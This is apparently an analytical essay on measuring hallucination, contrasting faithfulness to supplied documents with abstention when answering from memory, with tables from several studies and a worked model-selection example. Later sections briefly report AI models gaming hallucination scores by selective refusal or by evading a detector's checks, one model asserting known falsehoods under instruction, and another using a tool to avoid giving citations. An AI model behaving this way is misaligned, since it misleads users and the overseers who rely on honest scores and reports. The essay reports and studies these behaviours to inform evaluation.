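Rewarding faithful reasoning changes a model's weights. In *Stop Rewarding Hallucinated Steps*, Nie, Deng and colleagues (2026) examined small models that reason before they answer. A 1.5-billion-parameter model gave supported answers to 67% of questions about news articles, but only 6% of its reasoning was free of unsupported sentences. Rewarding only correct final answers can reinforce unsupported reasoning whenever the answer happens to be right.

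The method gives each sentence of the reasoning +1 if the passage supports it and −1 if not, provided the final answer is correct. When a sentence is unsupported, the system also cuts the reasoning there and has the model write a new continuation from the supported part. Training then favours the better continuation. The table gives averages over five sets of questions with passages.

| Training of the 1.5-billion-parameter model | Supported answers | Accuracy (F1) |
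|---|---|---|
| None | 66.2% | 44.9% |
| Reward for the final answer only | 77.3% | 38.7% |
| Rewards for each step | 79.8% | 62.3% |

The reward comes from a version of Vectara's detection model. Tamber and colleagues found that the open version of this detector had an average balanced accuracy of only 67% on individual claims, so even a noisy signal can be useful. Nie and colleagues tested only questions with passages. Their trained models would be well suited to testing whether a model that learns to reason only from its passage also becomes more cautious without one, which remains an open question.

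### Improving accuracy from memory

Lin, Gao and colleagues (2024) found in *FLAME* that training a model on well-sourced text can make it less truthful. They trained Llama-2-7B to write biographies from memory and scored the results with FActScore, the percentage of the facts in a text that a reference source supports. The model wrote some of the training biographies alone and others with search results. In preference training, the model sees two biographies and learns to favour one.

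| Version of the model | FActScore | Correct facts per biography | Wrong facts per biography |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 39.1 | 14.4 | 22.0 |
| Before training, with search results | 55.4 | 18.6 | 15.9 |
| After training on its own biographies | 37.9 | 13.4 | 21.8 |
| After training on search-based biographies | 35.7 | 13.5 | 23.7 |
| After learning to prefer its own more accurate biographies | 41.6 | 15.4 | 20.7 |
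| After learning to prefer search-based biographies to its own | 23.5 | 12.7 | 34.9 |

The search-based biographies were the most accurate training texts, but they produced the least accurate models. Lin and colleagues attribute this to unfamiliar facts. A biographer with search results can state an obscure birthplace because a source gives it. A model trained to imitate the text without the source picks up the habit of stating a birthplace, whether or not it has learned the correct one. Training on faithful outputs without their sources can therefore teach a model to make up facts.

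Their full method applies this lesson to a 70-billion-parameter model. For requests that call for facts, it trains the model on its own answers instead of human ones, then trains it to prefer its more accurate answers. FActScore rose by 5.6 points compared with standard training, and the model followed instructions at least as well. On unfamiliar subjects, the model tended to give less detail, a mild form of abstention. The tests, which used biographies and general instructions, didn't provide a source, so the results don't show whether the model also became more faithful to one.

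In *Is Factuality Enhancement a Free Lunch For LLMs?*, Bi, Liu and colleagues (2024) measured performance both with and without a source. They applied four methods that adjust a model's internal state or its word choices to bring out facts it has already learned. For the test with a source, they put altered facts in the prompt and asked questions that combine several of them. In one prompt, the official language of the United States is German, and the model should reason from that. The table gives results for Llama-2-7B-Chat.

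| Method | TruthfulQA, best answer | TruthfulQA, probability on true answers | FActScore | Followed the altered facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37.6% | 54.6% | 63.8 | 81.3% |
| DoLa | 32.9% | 60.8% | 61.3 | 66.5% |
| ICD | 46.3% | 69.1% | 66.3 | 64.9% |
| ITI | 37.0% | 54.7% | 62.4 | 67.5% |
| TruthX | 54.2% | 73.9% | 65.3 | 32.7% |

TruthX brought the largest gain on TruthfulQA and by far the largest loss in following the prompt. This fits the idea that memory and context compete. The models also assigned higher probability to the remembered answers and lower probability to the altered ones.

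But ITI lowered prompt-following by 14 points and barely improved factuality. Part of the loss may therefore be general damage to the model's reasoning, which these questions test heavily. DoLa's results call for the same caution as those from pruning, since DoLa raised the probability score but made the model worse at choosing the best answer.

The test with a source uses only statements that contradict the model's knowledge. ClashEval counts copying a false document as an error, so some of the decline would be an improvement by its standards. Bi and colleagues show that these methods make models less likely to follow false statements, but not that they make summaries of accurate documents less faithful.

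### Rewarding "I don't know"

Kalai and colleagues argue that models guess because most grading gives them no reason to abstain. In *TruthRL*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) provide direct evidence on this by training the same models under different reward schemes. Two of the schemes give +1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one, but one gives −1 for "I don't know" and the other gives 0.

During training, the model answers each question several times, and the method reinforces the answers that did better than the group:

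advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

If a pair contains a wrong answer and an abstention, the two-level scheme gives both −1, so neither is above average and the model learns nothing from the pair. The three-level scheme gives them −1 and 0, so the advantages are −1 and +1 and the model learns to abstain. If the pair contains an abstention and a correct answer, the three-level rewards are 0 and 1, and the model learns to answer.

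Wei and colleagues tested Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B on four sets of questions, with and without retrieved documents. Their average accuracy and error figures imply the following rates of answering wrongly instead of abstaining when the model didn't answer correctly.

| Training | Llama, no documents | Llama, with documents | Qwen, no documents | Qwen, with documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78% | 87% | 79% | 76% |
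| Imitating correct answers | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Imitating "I don't know" on unknown questions | 42% | 81% | 13% | 57% |
| Two-level reward | 100% | 100% | 99% | 96% |
| Three-level reward | 30% | 34% | 16% | 23% |

The three-level reward sharply reduced guessing both with and without documents, and training for correct answers alone nearly eliminated abstention in both settings. Across the study's eight training conditions, including no training, the rates with and without documents correlate at 0.83 for Qwen and 0.87 for Llama. Among the finished models in FACTS, by contrast, grounding was almost unrelated to this rate. Restraint in the two settings can therefore rise or fall together when the reward is the main thing that changes.

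This is the strongest evidence for a link, but it has two limits. If Wei and colleagues trained a separate model for each setting, their result shows only that the same reward works in both, not that restraint learned in one carries over to the other. They also graded answers for correctness rather than for support from the documents, so a model that ignored its document and answered correctly from memory would get full credit.

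Training the model to imitate "I don't know" reduced guessing less evenly. The researchers had the model try each question 256 times and relabelled the question as unknown if every attempt was wrong. The training cut Qwen's guessing rate from 79% to 13% without documents, but only from 76% to 57% with them. It also cut Qwen's accuracy without documents from 23% to 10%, so the model was declining many questions it could have answered. The three-level reward lowered that accuracy only to 19%.

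When Llama was given documents, the three-level reward raised its accuracy from 38% to 44%. The two-level reward raised it to 52%, but the model almost never abstained and got nearly all the remaining questions wrong. A developer who looked only at accuracy would still choose the two-level reward.

### Reasoning before answering

Developers often train reasoning models with rewards for correct final answers. The results for the two-level reward suggest that such training could make models less likely to abstain, whether or not they have a document. Nie and colleagues found that when small models were given passages, rewarding only the final answer led to a larger share of supported answers but more unsupported steps in the reasoning.

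*Domain-Grounded Evaluation of LLMs in International Student Knowledge* (Daitx and Amar, 2025) compared reasoning and standard models on questions about studying abroad. Without references, reasoning models tended to give broader answers, which helped on questions that span several subjects, but they sometimes added irrelevant material or left out a key item. With references, they were usually less faithful, because they added plausible requirements that the references didn't contain.

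But the reasoning versions of OpenAI's models were among the best on a second measure, which checks each part of an answer against the references. Daitx and Amar work for ApplyBoard, a company that advises students. They used the company's own questions and published the scores only as charts, so their comparison is better evidence of how reasoning models go wrong than of how often they do.

These mixed results match the earlier ones, in which thinking made some models more cautious and others less so. These comparisons can't separate the effect of training a model to reason from the effect of writing out more steps, because switching on thinking isn't the same as that training.

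The table sets the main interventions side by side. "No test" means that the study did not measure that side.

| Change | With a document | Without a document | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removing half the weights | Fewer unsupported claims, more omissions | Less recall; no test of abstention | Chrysostomou and colleagues; Jin and colleagues |
| Later stages of instruction tuning | Follows false passages less | Better average on tests that include recall; no test of abstention | Goyal and colleagues |
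| Muting layers and training on passages | Follows passages more, true or false | Right answers less likely; no test of abstention | Huang and colleagues |
| Boosting words from the source | Varies with the kind of passage | No change, by design | Zhang and colleagues |
| Rewarding supported reasoning steps | More faithful and more accurate | No test | Nie and colleagues |
| Training on search-based text without its sources | No test | More wrong facts | Lin and colleagues |
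| Training on the model's own accurate answers | No test | Higher share of correct facts | Lin and colleagues |
| Bringing out remembered facts | Follows altered facts less | Mixed, with large gains on TruthfulQA for some methods | Bi and colleagues |
| Rewarding only correct answers | Almost no abstention | Almost no abstention | Wei and colleagues |
| Penalising wrong answers but not abstention | Much less guessing | Much less guessing | Wei and colleagues |
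| Reasoning before answering | Often less faithful, but measures disagree | Mixed | Daitx and Amar |

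## What goes wrong when one score stands in for the other?

Among the FACTS models, faithfulness to a document barely predicts willingness to abstain, and training can improve one ability without the other. Yet product announcements and news reports often give a single "hallucination rate" without explaining what it covers. A buyer may use it to predict how a model will perform in a different use, a developer may report only the test that makes its model look good, and an evaluator may cite the rate as evidence that a model is honest.

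### Claims from 2025 and 2026

When Vectara replaced its leaderboard's articles in late 2025, it called the board the "de-facto resource" for learning how much models hallucinate, though the board tests only summaries. Vectara did mention systems that work from retrieved documents, but someone who sees only the ranking wouldn't know about that limit. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported a similar claim, that Vectara's correction tool had reduced hallucination rates in companies' AI systems to about 0.9%. The tool works with a detector that compares responses with sources, so the figure is weak evidence about answers given without a source.

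xAI's *Grok 4.1* (2025), a product announcement, has a section headed "Reduced Hallucinations". A note on method explains that the models could search the web and that the rate is the average share of claims in a response that contain an error. VentureBeat's *Musk's xAI launches Grok 4.1 with lower hallucination rate* gave the figures as a fall from 12.09% to 4.22%, compared with Grok 4 Fast. This is a useful result for people who use Grok with search. It doesn't show how the model treats a supplied document or what it does from memory, and in HalluHard, turning on search reversed the order of two leading models. xAI also used FActScore, which Lin and colleagues had used to grade biographies written from memory. Because xAI's models could search, the same test measured something else.

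A single hallucination rate can be hard to interpret, as OpenAI's launch of GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 shows. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra’s evaluation metrics*, used archived copies of the announcement to show that the model's reported rate changed from 4.2% to 2% and later back to 4.2%. OpenAI said that most evaluations vary by a few percentage points between runs, which is about as large as the rate itself. Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy told Forlini that the system card, the model's technical document, gives "barely any details about the evaluation", not even the number of test items. Without those details, a buyer can't judge which uses the figure applies to.

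A broad claim can still be right about both abilities. OpenAI's *GPT-5* system card announces "significant advances in reducing hallucinations". On FACTS, GPT-5 had a grounding score of 69.6%, compared with 36.2% for its predecessor o3, and its rate of answering wrongly instead of abstaining was 70%, compared with 96%. A reader needs both results to check the claim, because other upgrades, such as the one from Claude 4.1 Opus to Claude 4.5 Opus, improved grounding but made guessing more common.

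The substitution also happens in the other direction. VentureBeat's *z.ai's open source GLM-5 achieves record low hallucination rate* (2026) uses a result on closed-book questions to support a recommendation to businesses, and promotes GLM-5, a Chinese open-weight model, for turning source materials into reports and spreadsheets. It says that GLM-5 "leads the entire AI industry" with an Omniscience Index of −1, but Gemini 3 Pro scored 16 at about the same time. GLM-5 did have a low rate of answering wrongly instead of abstaining, which Artificial Analysis' *GLM-5* (2026) attributes to "abstaining more frequently".

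The published figures show that GLM-5 improved by abstaining more often, not by answering more questions correctly. Stanford HAI gives it a rate of 34%, which Artificial Analysis puts 56 points below that of its predecessor, GLM-4.7. GLM-4.7 had an index of −36. If we ignore partially correct answers, GLM-4.7 answered about 28% of the questions correctly and 64% wrongly, while GLM-5 answered about 25% correctly and 26% wrongly, and abstained on roughly half. Guessing less is a real improvement, but it doesn't show whether GLM-5 copies figures accurately from a company's accounts into a report. It is also doubtful that GLM-5's rate was a record low, since Jackson and colleagues had already found a rate of 26% for Claude 4.5 Haiku.

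The claim became less accurate as it spread. When Aurora Mobile, a software company, added GLM-5 to a platform that produces business documents, the investor-news site Rallies ran the headline *Aurora Mobile Rolls Out 744B-Parameter GLM-5, Cuts AI Hallucination by 35 Points*. That figure was the rise in the index, which combines right and wrong answers. The hallucination rate on that closed-book test had fallen by 56 points, but nobody had reported a change in hallucinations in documents.

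Careful publications also mix up measures. Stanford HAI's list of highlights gives the AA-Omniscience range of 22% to 94% under a heading about whether models can tell knowledge from belief. The next sentence gives a result from a different test, KaBLE, in which GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 98.2% to 64.4%. Someone who read only the highlights would think both results came from one benchmark.

### Choosing between two models

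Suppose a company wants a chatbot to answer customers' questions from its manuals and is choosing between Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5 mini. The results from Cheng and colleagues give the following rates.

| | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-5 mini |
|---|---|---|
| Fails a grounded task | 30.1% | 41.7% |
| Answers a closed-book question wrongly | 64.3% | 16.4% |
| Abstains on a closed-book question | 5.1% | 67.6% |

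A company that looks only at grounding will choose Flash. But some customers will ask about things that the manuals don't cover. If x is the share of such questions, the expected error rates, in percent, are

Flash = 30.1 × (1 − x) + 64.3 × x

GPT-5 mini = 41.7 × (1 − x) + 16.4 × x

The two are equal when 11.6 × (1 − x) = 47.9 × x, which gives x = 11.6 / 59.5, or about 19.5%.

| Questions outside the manuals | Errors, Gemini 2.5 Flash | Errors, GPT-5 mini |
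|---|---|---|
| None | 30.1% | 41.7% |
| 10% | 33.5% | 39.2% |
| 20% | 36.9% | 36.6% |
| 30% | 40.4% | 34.1% |
| 50% | 47.2% | 29.1% |

So once more than about a fifth of the questions fall outside the manuals, the less faithful model makes fewer errors.

This assumes that an abstention costs the company nothing, which few companies would accept, because a customer who gets no answer may phone the support line or buy from someone else. The threshold rises quickly as that cost increases.

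| Cost of an abstention, if a wrong answer costs 1 | GPT-5 mini is better when outside questions exceed |
|---|---|
| 0 | 19.5% |
| 0.25 | 26% |
| 0.5 | 41% |
| 0.75 | 92% |
| 1 | Never |

Flash is better whatever customers ask if an abstention is more than about 0.77 times as harmful as a wrong answer. Flash is the obvious choice for a quiz app, where a wrong guess does little harm. For questions about drug doses, a wrong answer may be many times more harmful than an abstention, and the threshold stays near 20%.

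The FACTS figures also differ from what the company would see in practice:

- **Grounded failures include unhelpful answers.** A vague reply fails the test even if everything in it is true. If half of the 11.6-point gap came from such replies, and the company didn't count them as errors, the threshold would fall to about 11%.
- **The judges make mistakes.** Their errors shrink real differences in faithfulness to about a third of their size. If the judges err equally on both models and the whole gap comes from unsupported claims, the true gap is about 32 points and the threshold is about 40%.
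- **The closed-book questions are unusually hard.** If only one in four outside questions were that hard, and both models answered the rest correctly, the threshold would be about 49%.
- **The closed-book test supplies no text.** A chatbot with a search system usually receives some passage from the manuals, even an irrelevant one. Joren and colleagues found that models abstain less when they have documents, so GPT-5 mini might lose some of its caution.

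The threshold could therefore be anywhere from about a tenth to a half, or higher if abstentions are harmful. The company would do better to estimate it from a sample of its customers' questions than to rely on the 19.5%. But it can't make the calculation from a grounding score.

For some pairs of models, the choice doesn't depend on the threshold. GPT-5 matches Gemini 2.5 Flash on grounding, so a buyer who used only that score might pick the cheaper model. But GPT-5 gives about half as many wrong answers from memory.

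### Averages that hide opposite results

Averaging the two scores hides information that a buyer needs. The main FACTS score is the average of four tests: grounding, closed-book questions, questions about images, and search. Gemini 3 Pro leads with 68.8%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro is second with 62.1%. Gemini 3 Pro's gains on closed-book questions and search outweighed its lower grounding score. A company that chose Gemini 3 Pro for its higher average would get the less faithful of the two models for summarizing its own documents.

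Models with similar averages can have opposite strengths.

| Model | FACTS average | Grounding | Closed-book accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 52.0% | 36.2% | 57.1% |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 51.3% | 62.1% | 30.6% |

The ranking in HKU Business School's *A New In-Depth Report of AI Large Language Models* (2025) has the same problem. Each model's final score is the average of its scores for avoiding factual errors and for faithfulness. Grok 3 scores 36 and 84, DeepSeek-R1 scores 52 and 68, and both get a final score of 60. HKU Business School concludes that trustworthy AI needs a "balanced enhancement" of both abilities, but a model with scores of 20 and 100 would also get 60.

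An average of accuracy scores also does not distinguish abstentions from wrong answers. GPT-5 mini gives the fewest wrong answers from memory, but it ranks 12th of 15 on the FACTS average because its abstentions count as failures.

VentureBeat expected the FACTS suite to become a standard reference for companies choosing models. It sensibly advised readers to look past the average to the test that matches their use, and noted that Gemini 2.5 Pro beats Gemini 3 Pro on grounding. But it also advised them to assume that "roughly one-third of the time, the raw model might just be wrong". That third is the gap between the leading model's average score and 100%, and it includes abstentions and vague answers as well as errors. It also comes largely from questions chosen to be hard, so it isn't an estimate of how often a model is wrong in ordinary use.

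Whoever designs the average may also have a stake in the result. Hacks/Hackers' *Google's New Benchmark Reveals Wide Gaps in AI Factual Accuracy*, written for journalists, points out that Google created FACTS and tops it. It credits Google with keeping some questions private and publishing its methods, but recommends independent replication. Separate scores reduce this problem a little, because readers can apply their own weights.

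### When developers optimise the score

A score tends to become less informative once developers try to raise it, a pattern known as Goodhart's law. Even if grounding scores used to predict a model's restraint when answering from memory, they could predict it less well once developers targeted them. Developers would look for the easiest way to raise the scores, and some methods, such as boosting words that appear in the source, don't change the model's answers when it has no source.

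The simplest way to avoid unsupported claims is to say less. FACTS fails evasive replies, but not every test does.

Vectara's hallucination rate excludes refusals, so a model can lower its rate by refusing articles it would summarise wrongly, without becoming any more faithful. Vectara's chart of the best 25 models limits this by including only models that summarised at least 95% of the articles, but a model within that limit could still lower its rate substantially. Suppose a model would hallucinate in 100 of 1,000 summaries. If it refused 50 of those 100 articles, its rate would fall from 10% to 50 / 950, or 5.3%, and it would still meet the 95% threshold. Real models can't predict their errors well enough to choose refusals this precisely.

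A model trained against a detector that misses some errors may also learn to avoid only the errors the detector catches.

Vectara replaced the articles in its summarising test because the best models' scores had become too close to rank them well. Hallucination rates rose sharply on the new articles, and Gemini 3 Pro missed the top 25. The close scores on the old articles aren't proof of gaming, since better summarising probably explains much of the clustering. But low rates on those short, familiar texts were a poor guide to how models would handle longer, harder ones, and moving to harder documents is a much smaller change than moving from documents to memory.

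Developers can also raise a reported score without changing the model. Forlini notes that, according to a disclaimer in the Astra announcement, the scores are the highest at any level of reasoning effort. Reuel and Hardy said companies can rerun tests under different conditions to get better numbers. Reporting the best of several noisy results makes a model look better than it is, and readers who see only one rate have no second figure to check it against.

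### Neither score tests for deception

Readers can also mistake a low hallucination rate for evidence that a model doesn't deceive people. Companies encourage this mistake when they describe a model's character instead of a test result. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), Elon Musk called Grok 4.5 "maximally truth-seeking" compared with its competitors. The phrase doesn't refer to any particular test, so readers might take a good score on either hallucination or deception as support for it.

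A model deceives when it states something it doesn't believe, and neither a grounded test nor a closed-book test gives it a reason to. A model could summarise every document accurately, admit when it doesn't know a fact, and still lie when an instruction or a goal favours lying. Tests such as MASK are designed to detect such lies.

Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5.1 shows why separate results help. Mythos 5.1 follows instructions to assert claims it knows to be false more often than recent Claude models do, if it judges the harm to be low. On closed-book questions, it abstains less than Mythos 5 and gives more right answers and more wrong ones, which leaves its net score slightly lower. Accuracy alone would have suggested an improvement, and neither accuracy nor the net score would have revealed the drop in honesty under pressure.

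Models that are about equally likely to resist pressure to lie can also differ in how often they guess. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a digest of Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, gives honesty rates of 90.3% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 89.1% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 on MASK, which tests whether models lie under pressure. On AA-Omniscience, Stanford HAI lists a 61% rate of answering wrongly instead of abstaining for Opus and 46% for Sonnet.

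Some deceptive behaviour doesn't involve a false claim about the world. Another system card, OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking*, has a separate set of tests for deception. One covers a behaviour OpenAI had found in an earlier model, which used a calculator tool to avoid giving citations. An answer produced this way could be correct and fully supported by its source.

### When one score is enough

The best argument for relying on a grounded score is that many products always supply a source. A tool that only summarises contracts, for example, never has to answer questions without one. Its buyer needs faithfulness to a document, so they aren't using the grounded score as a proxy for something else.

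Grounded tests are also easier to maintain. The document is the answer key, so a company can write a new test from last week's files, which no model has seen in training. The second version of FACTS kept the grounded prompts and changed only the judges and their instructions. A closed-book test needs verified answers, and it loses value as models learn the facts or developers train on the questions. Artificial Analysis has already had to remove easy questions from AA-Omniscience.

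The cost argument is weaker for a buyer than for the organiser of a public leaderboard, because a buyer rarely needs a precise figure. With 100 closed-book questions per model, the measured difference between Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5 mini would be about 48 points, give or take 12. Telling apart two models that differ by 5 points would take nearly 800 questions per model. A small private test can still detect the differences that matter most, and questions that stay private don't need replacing as often.

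A grounded score is enough by itself when all of the following hold:

- The documents are accurate, and the product is supposed to follow them.
- Nearly every question has its answer in the documents, or separate software blocks the ones that don't.
- The product makes no claims from the model's memory, for example in background explanations.
- Nobody uses the score as evidence that the model is honest in general.

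The second condition is the most likely to fail, because the document a product supplies may not contain the answer. If a contract tool lets users type their own questions, someone will eventually ask about case law that the contract doesn't cover. FaithEval showed that models that are good at answering from a passage can be bad at noticing when the answer is missing.

Developers can also legitimately use one score as a proxy for the other in some cases. When Wei and colleagues changed only how training rewarded abstention, guessing with documents and guessing without them rose and fell together. A team making that kind of change could test one setting every day and the other once a week. It would need to test both again after any other change, since tuning a model to follow passages or to recall more facts can make the two scores diverge.

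### A minimal set of tests

A small set of tests can cover both abilities by asking the same questions under different conditions. The last row is needed only for claims about honesty.

| Test | Results to report separately |
|---|---|
| Question with a document that contains the answer | Supported and helpful; unsupported; vague; declined |
| Same question, with the answer removed from the document | Abstained; right from memory; wrong |
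| Same question, no document | Right; wrong; abstained |
| Fact the model knows, with pressure to misstate it | Truthful; false; evasive |

The second test should use a document that still looks relevant, because that is what a search system usually returns. The third test should mix common and obscure facts, because a set of only hard questions exaggerates the benefit of abstaining. A product that searches the web needs the third test run again with search turned on.

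Anthropic's tests of Mythos Preview come close to this design. *Honesty & Hallucinations* describes separate tests for resistance to false premises, honesty under pressure and "input hallucinations". Input hallucinations include inventing the content of a missing input, such as a file the user forgot to attach, so the test for them is much like the second test in the table.

Repeating the tests also matters, because a model can give the right answer one day and a wrong one the next. For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, the first report from its chatbot project, the British fact-checking charity Full Fact asked leading models the same 22 questions every day for ten weeks. Its separate scoring criteria include factuality, transparency about uncertainty and consistency. Twenty-two questions are too few to rank similar models, but asking them daily can expose inconsistent answers.

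Each result should come with the number of questions, the exact instructions, the reasoning setting, whether the model could search, and how often the grader agrees with people. Publishing counts instead of a single rate lets readers calculate whichever measure they prefer. A buyer can then estimate how many of its own users' questions fall into each row, decide how bad an abstention is, and weight the results accordingly.
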